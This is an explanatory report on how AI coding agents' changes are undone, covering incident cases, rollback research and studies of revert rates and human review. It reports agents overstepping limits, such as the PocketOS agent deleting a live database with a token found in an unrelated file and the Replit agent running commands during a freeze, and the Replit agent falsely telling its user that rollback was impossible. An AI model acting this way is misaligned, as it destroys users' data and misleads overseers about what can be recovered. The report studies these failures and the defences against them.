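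| Effect | Example from the billing program | What reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Edits to tracked files | The agent switches the date order in `dates.py` | Git, if someone committed the earlier version |
| Changes to untracked files | The agent overwrites the file with local passwords, which Git ignores | A copy that someone made beforehand |
| Changes to a local database or service | The agent converts every stored invoice date to a new format | A database backup or a snapshot of the whole machine |
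| Changes to a remote system that offers an opposite action | The agent pays a supplier twice | A compensating action, which is a new action that offsets the old one, such as a refund |
| Effects that nobody can take back | The agent publishes the secret key for the payment service | Nothing, though the company can limit the harm by cancelling the key |

In the database example, restoring only the files would make things worse, because yesterday's code would misread the converted dates. A compensating action, such as a refund, doesn't bring back the earlier state either. The supplier's account then shows two payments and a correction, and the bank may have charged a fee for each.

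A leaked secret can seem to be gone while GitHub still stores it. Suppose an agent pushes a commit containing a key, notices the mistake, and moves the branch back. According to GitHub's *Scaling Git's garbage collection* (2022), GitHub doesn't normally remove data that no branch or tag contains, though it occasionally makes exceptions, usually for passwords and keys. Even if GitHub removes the key, someone may already have copied it, so the key's owner has to replace it.

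### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing. The founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into mismatched login details and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent a single command, which deleted the volume and the live customer database on it in nine seconds.

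The volume's backups disappeared with it, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. He restored that copy and spent the next day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. The old copy also did not match other systems. Newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

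Railway then recovered the data. Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company keeps extra off-site backups in case of disasters, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware reports that the recovery was apparently complete. So Crane's first account of the loss, which many people still repeat, is out of date. But neither he nor the agent could have restored those backups, because only Railway had access to them.

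Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could do far more than that. He says every Railway token has full powers, while Abdelwahab says narrower ones were available but the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice clear.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That is plausible, but a model writes such an explanation afterwards, from the record of the run, so it is weak evidence of what led to the command.

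### The 48,000 files

In September 2026, a developer alleged on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of his working files in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the post is no longer online, and Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, found no independent confirmation of the loss.

The developer was working on software for analysing stock options. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), he wanted the agent to test its fixes on a copy of the files and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven jobs he gave it went well. The last was to rebuild the copy, which he called the mirror.

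The existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror first. The mirror contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to folders elsewhere on the disk. According to the developer's analysis, the script left the junctions in place but deleted the files in the folders they pointed to. Its log recorded 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror and the rest were the originals that the mirror was meant to protect.

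The script also reached the `.git` folder. Git's index survived, so Git could still list thousands of file names, but the stored contents were gone. The developer admitted he had no up-to-date copy on a remote server. Other Reddit users suggested file recovery programs and Windows shadow copies, but there is no report that he recovered anything.

The agent did report the damage promptly, telling him to stop and read because it had broken something. By then the script had finished.

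### A rollback that the agent called impossible

In the Replit case of July 2025, the agent overstated the loss. Jason Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, was testing Replit's coding agent when it deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies from his live database, according to Fortune (2025). The deletion happened during a freeze meant to prevent such changes, and the agent reported that it had run commands without permission.

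Lemkin wrote, in posts reproduced by LatestLY, that the agent told him Replit's rollback didn't cover databases and that it had destroyed every earlier version. Both statements were false. Lemkin found that the rollback worked, and he recovered the data himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, then said that the company had backups and could restore a whole project with one click. Replit also began separating development databases from live ones automatically.

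The Stack attributes much of the drama to Lemkin's willingness to believe the agent. That is a little harsh, since a customer might expect Replit's own agent to give correct information about what Replit can restore. But a model's statement about its tools can be as wrong as its statement about a bug, and a user who believed the agent in this case would have given up on data that was still there.

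### Mistaking live data for something disposable

In two other cases from 2026, the agent used an ordinary tool on the wrong system. In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, Antipov (2026) relays a Reddit user's account of how Claude Opus 5 erased the database of a personal website. The agent ran a command from Prisma, a database tool, to compare two versions of the database's structure. Prisma empties and rebuilds a "shadow" database for this comparison, and the agent had specified the live database as the shadow.

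Prisma cleared all 22 tables and began rebuilding them from outdated instructions, so two newer tables disappeared. The owner could restore most of the data from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild parts of the site.

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Alexey Grigorev describes using Claude Code to set up a new website with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes servers and databases according to a written plan. Because of a mistake in setting up his new laptop, Terraform could not correctly identify which systems were real, according to Fortune (2026). As a result, cleaning up apparent duplicates deleted his live course platform, including years of data. He recovered the data with help from AWS support. Grigorev teaches Terraform himself, as he says in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, so this wasn't simply a beginner's mistake.

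In each of these cases except Replit's, the agent deleted something because it assumed, without checking, that it was a test system, a copy or a duplicate. False premises like these were also the most common cause of failure in the Terminal-Bench runs. The cases can't show how common such accidents are, since people post about disasters and not about clean-ups that went well.

### When the undo step destroys work

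An agent can also do damage while trying to undo its own bad edits, for example when a hard reset removes the user's uncommitted work along with them. *Three Claude Code data-loss incidents from destructive git in fourteen days*, by yurukusa, describes three separate reports of Claude Code destroying uncommitted work with Git commands between 25 April and 8 May 2026, from users on different operating systems and versions.

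Such reports need checking. One developer who blamed Claude Code for repeated hard resets later found that a tool he had written was running them.

Rewriting a project's history can destroy committed work too, including dropped commits that people could normally find through the reflog. `git filter-repo`, a separate tool that removes files from every past commit, also runs Git's garbage collector, which deletes commits that no branch or tag contains.

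In *How I recovered code that Claude lost*, a developer describes a command that removed a note and a folder of documents from a repository's history. The command also permanently deleted lost commits that he might otherwise have recovered, and his backup was no use. It included the `--force` option, which overrides a safeguard that limits the tool to fresh copies of a repository.

He recovered most of his files in full from Claude Code's own log, which had recorded the text of files whenever the agent wrote, edited or read them. This took a few hours of guiding an agent through the log, and the Git history was still lost. This kind of recovery works best when an agent wrote nearly all the code, as it had here, because a log can't restore lines that the agent never saw.

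People use `git filter-repo` to remove leaked passwords because it is thorough. It normally rewrites every branch, so a side branch like `rescue` in the worked recovery protects against an ordinary reset but not against this command. The safe course is to copy the whole folder elsewhere before running it.

### Repeating an outside action after a restore

Restoring a run can also cause new damage if the agent forgets something it has already done. Suppose an agent pays Bob $500 and then crashes. The scaffold restores the checkpoint from just before the payment. The bank still has a record of the payment, but the agent's context doesn't, so the agent pays Bob again.

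Banks and payment services have a standard protection against duplicate payments. The program attaches a unique reference to each payment, and if the same reference arrives twice, the service returns the first result without paying again. This works for an ordinary program that saves its request and repeats it exactly. But Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACRFence* that an agent writes a new request after a restore. If it also makes up a new reference, the service processes the request as a new payment.

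The experiment used Claude Code running Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten runs without one. Because the checkpoint was placed directly before the payment, the results show that the problem can occur, but not how often it would.

Rewinding an agent can also restore a permission it has already used. Suppose a manager issues a single-use code to approve deleting one customer's data. An employee has the agent delete the data, rewinds the agent to just after the approval, and tells it to delete a different customer's data. The agent has the code again and no record of having used it.

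The second deletion went through in both trials where the simulated service checked only that the code was genuine. When the service kept a list of used codes, it rejected every attempt. Keeping such a list is therefore a known solution to this part of the problem, and it belongs in the service rather than the agent.

Zheng and colleagues also found complaints about repeated or leftover outside effects in all 12 agent frameworks they looked at. None of the frameworks guaranteed that an action would happen exactly once. However, some of the complaints have little to do with restoring a run. For example, a Cursor user objected that undoing one agent's work also undid another's.

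Their proposed defence, ACRFence, keeps a log of irreversible actions that a restore doesn't touch. After a restore, a second model compares each new request with the log:

- If the request has the same purpose as an earlier one, such as the same amount to the same person, the agent gets the old result and nothing happens twice.
- If it differs in a way that matters, ACRFence blocks it and shows the agent the earlier action. The agent can go ahead only by explicitly starting a new branch of the run.
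- If it would reuse a spent approval, ACRFence tells the agent so before it makes the request.

Nobody has built or tested ACRFence yet, and the comparison could go wrong, since two separate $500 bills from Bob might look like one payment sent twice. For payments, a simpler option needs no second model. The payment tool can build the reference from something that stays the same, such as the invoice number, instead of letting the agent invent one. The bank's ordinary check would then catch the repeat.

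### Snapshots combined with compensating actions

Another system, described in *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tries to reverse changes to outside services as part of the rollback. It runs the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent's commands can reach, and saves the sandbox's files and running programs. It can't save an outside service in the same way, so it records how to reverse each change the agent makes there.

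Suppose the billing agent changes the due date on 40 invoices in a remote database and then adds two new invoices. Planarian would handle it like this:

1. A proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the database, intercepts the first request.
2. The proxy saves the 40 rows as they were, makes the change and notes which rows it affected. The database treats these three steps as one transaction, so either all of them happen or none do.
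3. The proxy does the same for the second request, noting the two new rows.
4. If someone orders a rollback, the proxy works backwards. It deletes the two new invoices and then puts back the 40 old rows.
5. Planarian restores the files and programs in the sandbox, so that they match the database again.

The agent keeps its conversation and gets a description of the restored state and of what happened in earlier attempts, so it is less likely to forget an action and repeat it.

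All this takes little extra time. On 50 database tasks, Planarian added 3% to the total time, even though it took a snapshot after every request. It added 1% on nine system administration tasks from Terminal-Bench and less than 3% on 16 tasks that involved building and configuring software. These increases are small mainly because Planarian can take most snapshots while the agent waits for the model's next reply. Guo and colleagues measured this by replaying recorded commands from GPT-5.6-luna, so the figures show the added time, not whether agents solved more tasks.

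The paper also reports that Planarian improved task quality by up to 15 times, but the gains were in video games and don't show that Planarian helps agents write better software. In a Mario game, an agent that could return to an earlier point after dying reached 15 times the score of an agent that couldn't within 100 steps. In Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft, the score was 1.4 times as high. Part of the gain didn't come from rollback, since taking snapshots without allowing rollback also raised the scores, perhaps by changing the timing of the game.

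Planarian's compensating actions also cover only changes to SQL databases. The proxy rejects any request it doesn't know how to reverse, which is safe but means an agent couldn't send emails or make payments through it. Even when the proxy accepts a request, restoring the old rows can't undo effects outside the database, such as customers having already seen the wrong due dates.

The proxy handles only requests made through MCP, a standard way of connecting agents to outside services. The PocketOS agent deleted the database with `curl`, a terminal command that sends requests directly to a web address. Planarian presumably would not have reversed the deletion, though a sandbox without network access would have blocked it.

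Guo and colleagues also assume that nobody else is changing the same data, which often isn't true in a working company. If a customer pays one of the 40 invoices before the rollback, putting back the old row could erase the record of the payment.

### Permissions and backups

No rollback system covers everything, so it makes sense to keep an agent away from anything that can't be restored. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Most commonly, the user had given the agent full access without a sandbox, and the agent tried to use the setting for the user's home folder to define a temporary folder, then deleted the home folder by mistake. A sandbox could have protected the user's own files even if the agent had made the same mistake.

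A sandbox that allowed changes only inside the mirror should also have protected the 48,218 files, since the originals were elsewhere on the disk. But Antipov notes that Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't run on Windows without WSL2, which provides a Linux system inside Windows.

Written instructions are much weaker than limits on what an agent can access. Crane's project had explicit safety rules and Lemkin's had a freeze, but both agents could still run the command. A token that worked only for the staging environment would have stopped the PocketOS deletion, whatever the agent believed about the volume. Similarly, an agent that only needs to look at a live database can use a read-only account.

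Service providers can also make a deletion reversible by delaying it. Railway's website already held deleted volumes for 48 hours before erasing them, but the older interface that the agent used erased them immediately. Railway has since added the same delay there, so people can undo a mistaken deletion if they notice it within 48 hours.

Backups protect against accidents that permissions don't prevent, but only if they are out of the agent's reach. A `.git` folder sits on the same disk as the project, so a script that deletes one can delete the other. Pushing commits to a remote server protects the code, as long as the agent can't delete or overwrite the branches there. A database needs its own backup, preferably under a separate account.

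How often someone makes that backup determines how much data an accident can permanently destroy. A nightly copy would have limited PocketOS's loss to a day of bookings, even without Railway's help. Restoring a backup once as a trial, before anything goes wrong, is also worthwhile because it shows whether the copy works. Crane and Lemkin both believed at first that data was gone when a usable copy existed.

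## How often merged agent changes are reverted or fixed, and by whom

Most faulty changes made by agents are ordinary code that passes the tests and gets merged, and the fault is found days or weeks later. Suppose someone merges the billing agent's first edit, which corrected the invoices but broke payroll. Researchers who study public repositories can check whether anyone later reverts the change, merges a follow-up fix (a later change that corrects the fault) or rewrites the lines.

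| What researchers count | Example from the billing program | What the count misses | What it includes besides faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverts | A colleague cancels the merged change with `git revert` | Faulty changes that someone repairs or undoes by hand | Good changes that someone withdraws for another reason, such as a postponed release |
| Follow-up fixes | A later pull request gives payroll its own date setting | Slow fixes, fixes in other files and fixes inside larger changes | Repairs of older faults in the same file, unless someone checks each case |
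| Rewritten lines | Someone changes the line that sets the date order | Faults that nobody has found | Renaming, reformatting and new features |

If the user restores a checkpoint or resets the agent's branch before sharing it, the public repository usually has no record of the rollback. These counts therefore measure only what happens to changes after people merge them, and can't show how often people roll back agents' work overall.

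### Revert rates

Khosravani and Mockus (2026) made the largest comparison, in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*. They used World of Code, an archive of more than 180 million Git repositories, to compare three agents' commits with human commits in the same projects.

| Agent | Agent commits later reverted | Human commits later reverted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% |
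| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% |

Developers reverted Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human commits and Aider's 82% less often, but they reverted OpenHands' commits 34% more often. Khosravani and Mockus suggest that people use OpenHands more in brand-new projects, where they commit more experiments.

To find the agents' commits, the researchers searched for an agent's own account, its standard text in the commit message, or a tag such as "(aider)" after the developer's name. Searching for Claude Code's account alone found 28,154 commits, and adding the message text raised the total to 850,157. In hand-checked samples, the account matches were always right, but the message matches were right only 75% of the time in one snapshot of the archive and about 90% in a later one. An agent's commit counts as human if it has none of these signs, so the human rates include some agents' work.

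Khosravani and Mockus don't explain how they identified reverts. They identified bug fixes by keywords in commit messages and may have done the same for reverts, since `git revert` puts "Revert" in the commit message by default. That method would miss changes undone by hand.

Figures from companies are scarce, but Microsoft's *Ten Months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime* (2026) reports revert rates for the open-source repository behind its .NET platform. Between May 2025 and March 2026, the team merged 535 pull requests from GitHub's Copilot agent and later reverted 3 of them (0.6%), compared with 33 of the 4,251 other merged pull requests (0.8%). Because only three were reverted, Copilot's underlying rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.6%. The other pull requests include 666 automatic updates by bots, and most of the team's own pull requests now involve AI in some way,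 so the comparison group isn't purely human.

In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) reports rates about ten times as high. He counts 11.5% of human pull requests as reverted within 90 days of merging, compared with 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% for Devin, an agent that takes on whole tasks. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code didn't differ significantly from the human rate.

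His method probably explains the high rates. For each pull request, he took the file it had changed most and looked for later commits to that file whose messages resembled a revert. Such a commit could be reverting someone else's change, and a file that many people edit will have more of them. The differences between agents may therefore partly reflect which files they worked on. The narrower counts of around 1% are more believable estimates of the share of changes that people revert.

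Review before merging can also hide a difference in how often agents and people make mistakes. Suppose each group proposes 100 changes, and 20 of the agents' are faulty but only 5 of the people's. If reviewers reject 18 of the agents' faulty changes and 3 of the people's, two faulty changes from each group are merged. That is 2.4% of the agents' merged changes and 2.1% of the people's, although the agents made four times as many mistakes. These numbers are invented, but the .NET team did close about a third of Copilot's pull requests without merging them, compared with 13% of those by Microsoft employees.

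### Follow-up fixes

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for repairs instead of reverts. They followed 6,774 merged pull requests by five agents and 5,044 by people in the same popular open-source repositories. The agents' pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025 and come from AIDev, a public collection that Kraishan also used.

A later pull request counted as a candidate fix for an agent's change if it was merged into the same repository within 30 days, was labeled a fix, and changed at least one of the same files. Files that nearly every change touches, such as changelogs, didn't count. Of the 4,505 merged agent changes with a full 30 days of data, 22.9% had at least one candidate fix.

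Most candidates did not repair the earlier change. Two researchers labelled 50 pairs of pull requests by hand and agreed on 45, and Claude Opus 4.8 then classified the other 4,716 pairs. One researcher checked a sample of the model's labels and confirmed 54 of the 60 pairs labelled as direct fixes. In total, 203 agent merges (4.5%) had a verified fix.

That 4.5% isn't comparable with the human rate, because the agent data run a month later. Over the same period, 74 of 2,012 agent merges had a verified fix (3.68%), compared with 95 of 4,063 human merges (2.34%). Within the 218 repositories that had both kinds, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent merges (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The odds are the number of merges with a fix divided by the number without one. Because fixes are this rare, the odds ratio means that agent merges were about 1.6 times as likely to have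 a fix.

The absolute difference between the two groups is about 13 merges needing a fix per 1,000. The interval includes both a barely noticeable difference and a more than twofold one. The search misses slow fixes and fixes in other files, so the true rates for both groups are probably higher.

Merged agent pull requests with more commits were more likely to need a fix later. Within a repository, and with the number of changed files held equal, a pull request with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of a verified fix. As with long runs, the cause may be a repair loop or just a hard task.

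### How low revert rates and extra fixes fit together

A faulty change often contains something useful. Reverting the billing agent's edit would bring back the invoice bug, while giving invoices and payroll separate date settings would keep both correct. Programmers call this fixing forward, and it counts as a follow-up fix rather than a revert.

Codex's record fits this explanation. In Kraishan's data, reverts followed Codex's merges about half as often as human merges, yet Codex had the highest rate of verified fixes among the five agents, at 5.5%. The two studies selected repositories differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

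The census and the study of follow-up fixes also cover largely different agents, so the low revert rate for Claude Code and the elevated fix rate for agents as a group mostly describe different products. When Khosravani and Mockus compared their archive with AIDev, they found that Codex had opened 814,522 pull requests but left only 843 recognisable commits. Claude Code had 850,157 commits but only 5,137 pull requests, and the 30-day fix rate includes only 63 of its merges.

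Another approach starts from a bug fix and traces the faulty code back to the change that introduced it. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, applied it to 2,275 merged agent pull requests and 2,275 human ones from Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely as the human ones to introduce a bug, or less likely, and most of the differences weren't statistically significant.

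Khosravani and Mockus tried a rougher version, checking who had made the last commit to a file before a person fixed a bug in it. Agents had made that commit 0.33 to 0.56 times as often as their share of commits would predict. The researchers treat this as their weakest evidence because many recent commits are missing from the archive. The measure also counts only bug fixes by people, so if agents fix many of their own bugs, the ratio would be low even if their code had as many bugs as anyone's.

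### How long agents' code lasts

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) examined 648,959 lines of code from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 repositories. By the end of 2025, later commits had changed or deleted 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the human ones. If agent code were often bad enough to throw away, one would expect later commits to replace it sooner than human code.

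The hazard ratio for agent-written lines compared with human-written lines was 0.83 (95% interval 0.75 to 0.93). At any given time, an agent's line that was still unchanged was 17% less likely to change next than an unchanged human line in the same repository.

These figures weight every pull request equally. If every line is weighted equally instead, a few very large pull requests dominate (one supplied 41.6% of Devin's lines), and the difference is no longer significant. There was also no clear difference in the first two weeks after merging, when one would expect people to replace the worst code.

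Code can also last for reasons other than quality. Developers may leave it alone because nobody uses it or because nobody understands it well enough to change it.

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab then repeated the comparison in 88 ways in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), varying, for example, how they tracked a line and what counted as a change. For agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly Copilot, 24 of 44 analyses found that the agents' code lasted longer than human code, and only one found the opposite. For Devin, none of the 22 comparisons within the same repositories found a difference. But only 31 repositories contained both Devin's code and human code, so the researchers could have detected only a difference of about threefold or more.

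Newer data are less favourable to agents. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked lines of code in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026. Overall, agents' lines changed at about the same rate as human ones (hazard ratio 1.11, interval 0.85 to 1.45), but bug fixes changed agents' lines at a 51% higher rate (interval 6% to 116%). Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human ones. The hazard ratio for reverts was 1.42, but the interval (0.57 to 3.54) is too wide to tell whether people revert agents' lines more or less often than human ones.

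The bug-fix result depends on which commits are counted as bug fixes. Xia and Miller used rules based on file types and commit messages, with a language model for the unclear cases, and their labels agreed closely with one researcher's on a sample of 100 commits. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab found that simple keyword rules often mislabel commits. For example, the rules labeled a commit with the message "fix: update PHP SDK code style to fix failing workflow" as a bug fix, though the message describes a style change.

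When language models classified the commits and the results were corrected for the models' errors, bug fixes made up about 24% of both the commits that changed agents' code and those that changed human code. Rerunning Xia and Miller's design on the study's own, older data showed that the extra bug fixing depended on the classifier.

Some extra bug fixing still seems likely, though the amount is much less certain. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found a similar excess, and they checked whether each fix repaired the earlier change instead of relying on the fix's label.

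### Who makes the repairs

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found 263 verified fixes to merged agent changes. The agent that made the original change opened 69.6% of the fixes, people opened 27.4%, and other agents or bots opened 3.0%. Copilot opened 95% of the fixes to its own merged changes, while Codex opened 59% of the fixes to its own. People opened 89.1% of the fixes to merged human changes.

These shares imply that people opened about 16 repair pull requests per 1,000 agent merges and about 24 per 1,000 human merges. The periods don't match exactly, but people evidently didn't open repair pull requests at a higher rate for agent merges than for human ones.

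Other studies give people a larger share of the work, partly because they count different things.

| Work counted | Done by agents or bots | Done by people |
|---|---|---|
| Verified fixes to agents' merges within 30 days | 72.6% | 27.4% |
| Bug fixes that changed agents' lines | Nearly half | More than half |
| All later commits to files that agents created | 16.8% | 83.2% |

The second row comes from Xia and Miller. The third comes from *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, in which Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) tracked 508 files in 100 repositories. The most common type of commit to these files added features (21.8%), and only 11.7% were fixes, compared with 16.8% for files that people had created. They left out Codex and counted any commit without an agent's name as human, which probably inflates the human share.

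People make many, but not all, of the repairs to agents' merged code, and this work seems to grow as agents write more of a project. Xia and Miller found that when the agent-written share of a repository was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a human commit in the following month was corrective were about 9% higher. Agents' lines also changed faster, relative to human ones, in projects that merged more pull requests without review. Both results are correlations, and projects that rely heavily on agents may differ in other ways.

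The authorship figures are also weak evidence of who noticed the fault. If a user finds a bug in code that Codex wrote and tells Codex to repair it, the data show Codex fixing its own work. "The same agent" means only the same product, and the new run may have no information from the old one. A developer may also have an agent write a fix and then submit it under their own name, in which case the data credit the fix to a human.

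Most of these pull requests date from 2025, and agents may now make a larger share of the repairs. That wouldn't necessarily mean that they were finding the faults themselves. In the .NET repository, for example, a maintainer explicitly requested every pull request that Copilot opened, including any that repaired its earlier work.

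## What people contribute when they step in

Authorship records show who submitted a repair, but not what that person knew or decided. When the user of the billing program gives up and restores yesterday's version, they do several jobs at once. They notice that the agent has been pursuing the wrong goal, know which date order payroll needs, and judge that none of the special cases is worth keeping. They also have the authority to discard the agent's work, and customers will complain to them if Monday's invoices are wrong. A test, a fixed rule or a second model could take over some of these jobs much more easily than others.

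### Recognising the real goal

The user asked for correct invoice dates but wanted correct dates everywhere. A test will catch that difference only if its author thought of it. A fixed rule could help, such as requiring the agent to list everything that uses a function before changing it. A second model could probably do more, since a reviewing model given the payroll export could flag it for checking. But it couldn't identify a purpose that nobody had written down, so someone would still have to ask the user.

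People still make most of the decisions about goals. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a model sorted the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by who had made them. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. These figures describe how people divide the work with the agent today and don't show which decisions an agent would get wrong.

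Anthropic also looked at sessions that ran into trouble, such as a failed test, repeated attempts at the same thing or a frustrated user. Of these sessions, 4% ended in verified success for apparent novices, compared with 15% for experts. Verified success means that the model rated the goal as met and found hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices gave up with no code written in 19% of troubled sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

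Expertise here means knowing the subject, so an accountant who has never used Python but can say exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert. Users rated intermediate achieved at least partial success about as often as experts (80–81%, compared with 60% for novices), so most of the benefit came from basic competence. However, Claude rated both expertise and outcome from the same transcripts, and it judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. A session that went badly may therefore have made its user look less expert.

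### Supplying missing facts

Facts are easier to hand over because the agent can read them without help once someone has written them down. Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026) give an example from Google in *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*. They asked the agent to speed up ADK, the company's toolkit for building agents, without changing its public interface.

The first run lasted two hours, and the agent had no information about how the team reviews code. It found real bottlenecks, but one of its changes subtly altered a public data format, and it ran only 216 of the nearly 17,000 tests. The team then added its written guidelines to the repository and asked for a pull request that the maintainers would approve. In the second run, the agent read 12 guideline files, worked for 11 hours and ran every test. It caught a bug in its own code three minutes before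 it finished.

The guidelines can't explain all of the improvement, since the second run was also much longer and used a mode that kept the goal in view. The account also comes from a launch post for the model. Still, most of the faults in the first run were the kind that a page of instructions could prevent.

Written guidelines cover only what someone expected to matter. If everyone in the billing office knows that payroll puts the month first in dates, nobody may have thought to write it down. Some agents ask people about such gaps. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of how people use Claude Code, which jc-aiwiki summarises, the agent asked for clarification on complex tasks more than twice as often as people interrupted it.

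### Choosing which work to keep

In the second ADK run, the agent proposed six optimisations, and the reviewers shipped two. These cut the time ADK spends preparing long sessions by about 40% and its loading time by 21%. The agent had already run the full set of tests, so the reviewers must have applied some further standard to the other four. They also kept parts of the code from the flawed first run, which a complete rollback would have removed.

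The agent was a poor judge of which changes to keep. The team had asked for changes that the maintainers would approve, but the maintainers rejected four of the agent's six. This is only one case, and a second model might choose better if the team wrote down why those four were rejected.

### Help from reviewers

Pull requests record some of what people do before a change is merged. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) inspected by hand 717 pull requests that agents had opened in repositories with at least 500 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks). For the 364 that were merged, they recorded whether the agent had revised its work after feedback or a reviewer had added commits.

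| Agent | Merged pull requests | Agent revised after feedback | Reviewer added commits | Neither | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 167 | 0 | 1 | 165 | 1 |
| Devin | 107 | 14 | 11 | 74 | 8 |
| Copilot | 49 | 13 | 16 | 11 | 9 |
| Cursor | 33 | 1 | 0 | 30 | 2 |
| Claude Code | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| All | 364 | 28 | 28 | 288 | 20 |

People visibly helped with 15.4% of the merged pull requests, and nearly all of those came from Copilot or Devin. Peralta and colleagues suggest that the projects using these two agents have stricter review habits. Users may also have corrected Codex or Cursor before the pull request existed, and that help wouldn't appear in the record.

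Reviewers' help was often modest. They commonly dealt with missing tests, the settings for automatic checks or a project's conventions, and less often with the main logic of the change. Better instructions or an automatic check could replace much of this work.

### Why reviewers reject agents' work

Rejecting a pull request is the kind of rollback that takes the least work, because the main version never changes. Peralta and colleagues inspected 353 rejections and attributed 35.7% to a clear failure by the agent, such as failing tests. Another 31.2% were due to the project's workflow, such as duplicate or outdated work, and the remaining 33.1% had no visible reason.

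Of the rejections the researchers could explain, 53% were the agent's fault. They conclude that rejections greatly overstate agents' errors, but that goes too far, because some of the unexplained rejections may also have been errors.

Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, sorted another 562 rejected pull requests by the main reason for rejection. Nobody had meaningfully engaged with 228 of them before they closed. Another 142 were duplicates, some of which might have been prevented by a search for similar pull requests, and 99 failed the project's builds or tests. Only 58, about one in ten, were unwanted, wrong or incomplete in ways that a maintainer had to point out.

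Reviewers spend time even on fixes they reject. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) reports that projects rejected 46% of the bug fixes proposed by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude. Rejected fixes received about as many comments as merged ones. Among those rejected for a faulty implementation, the median fix had 103 changed lines to review.

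### Interruptions during a run

Pull requests don't show what happens while the agent is working. Anthropic's February study found that new users interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. A turn is everything the agent does between two messages from the user.

Experienced users also gave the agent more freedom. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share passed 40% among the most experienced. With automatic approval, users have to interrupt the agent to stop a bad command instead of refusing it beforehand. The figures don't show how many interruptions stopped a failing repair and how many just added a detail.

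Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also concludes that people remain involved as AI takes over parts of AI research. But that involvement can mean rescuing an agent from a repair loop or just telling it which feature to build next.

### Approving dangerous commands

Many coding agents can ask for permission before they run a command. The results in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggest that people are very bad at judging these requests, although this is where they should help most, since some commands can't be undone.

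A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester chose. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more earlier requests.

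Anthropic's automatic check, a model that reviews each command, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers blocked only six that the check had allowed. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, so adding a person's approval to the check would have raised the share blocked by about half a percentage point.

Anthropic sells the product and had just made the automatic check its default, so it had an interest in this result. The testers also worked in an artificial project, and people may pay more attention when their own files are at risk. The experiment does not show how many harmless commands the check would have blocked. But even if real users caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers, they would still miss most of them.

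People seem to think harder about larger questions. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of command requests but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Other factors may contribute to this gap, since most commands are harmless and few need rejecting, and users may reject a plan simply because they have changed their minds. Still, it seems better to ask someone once whether to restore yesterday's version, with a list of what they would lose, than to ask about every command involved.

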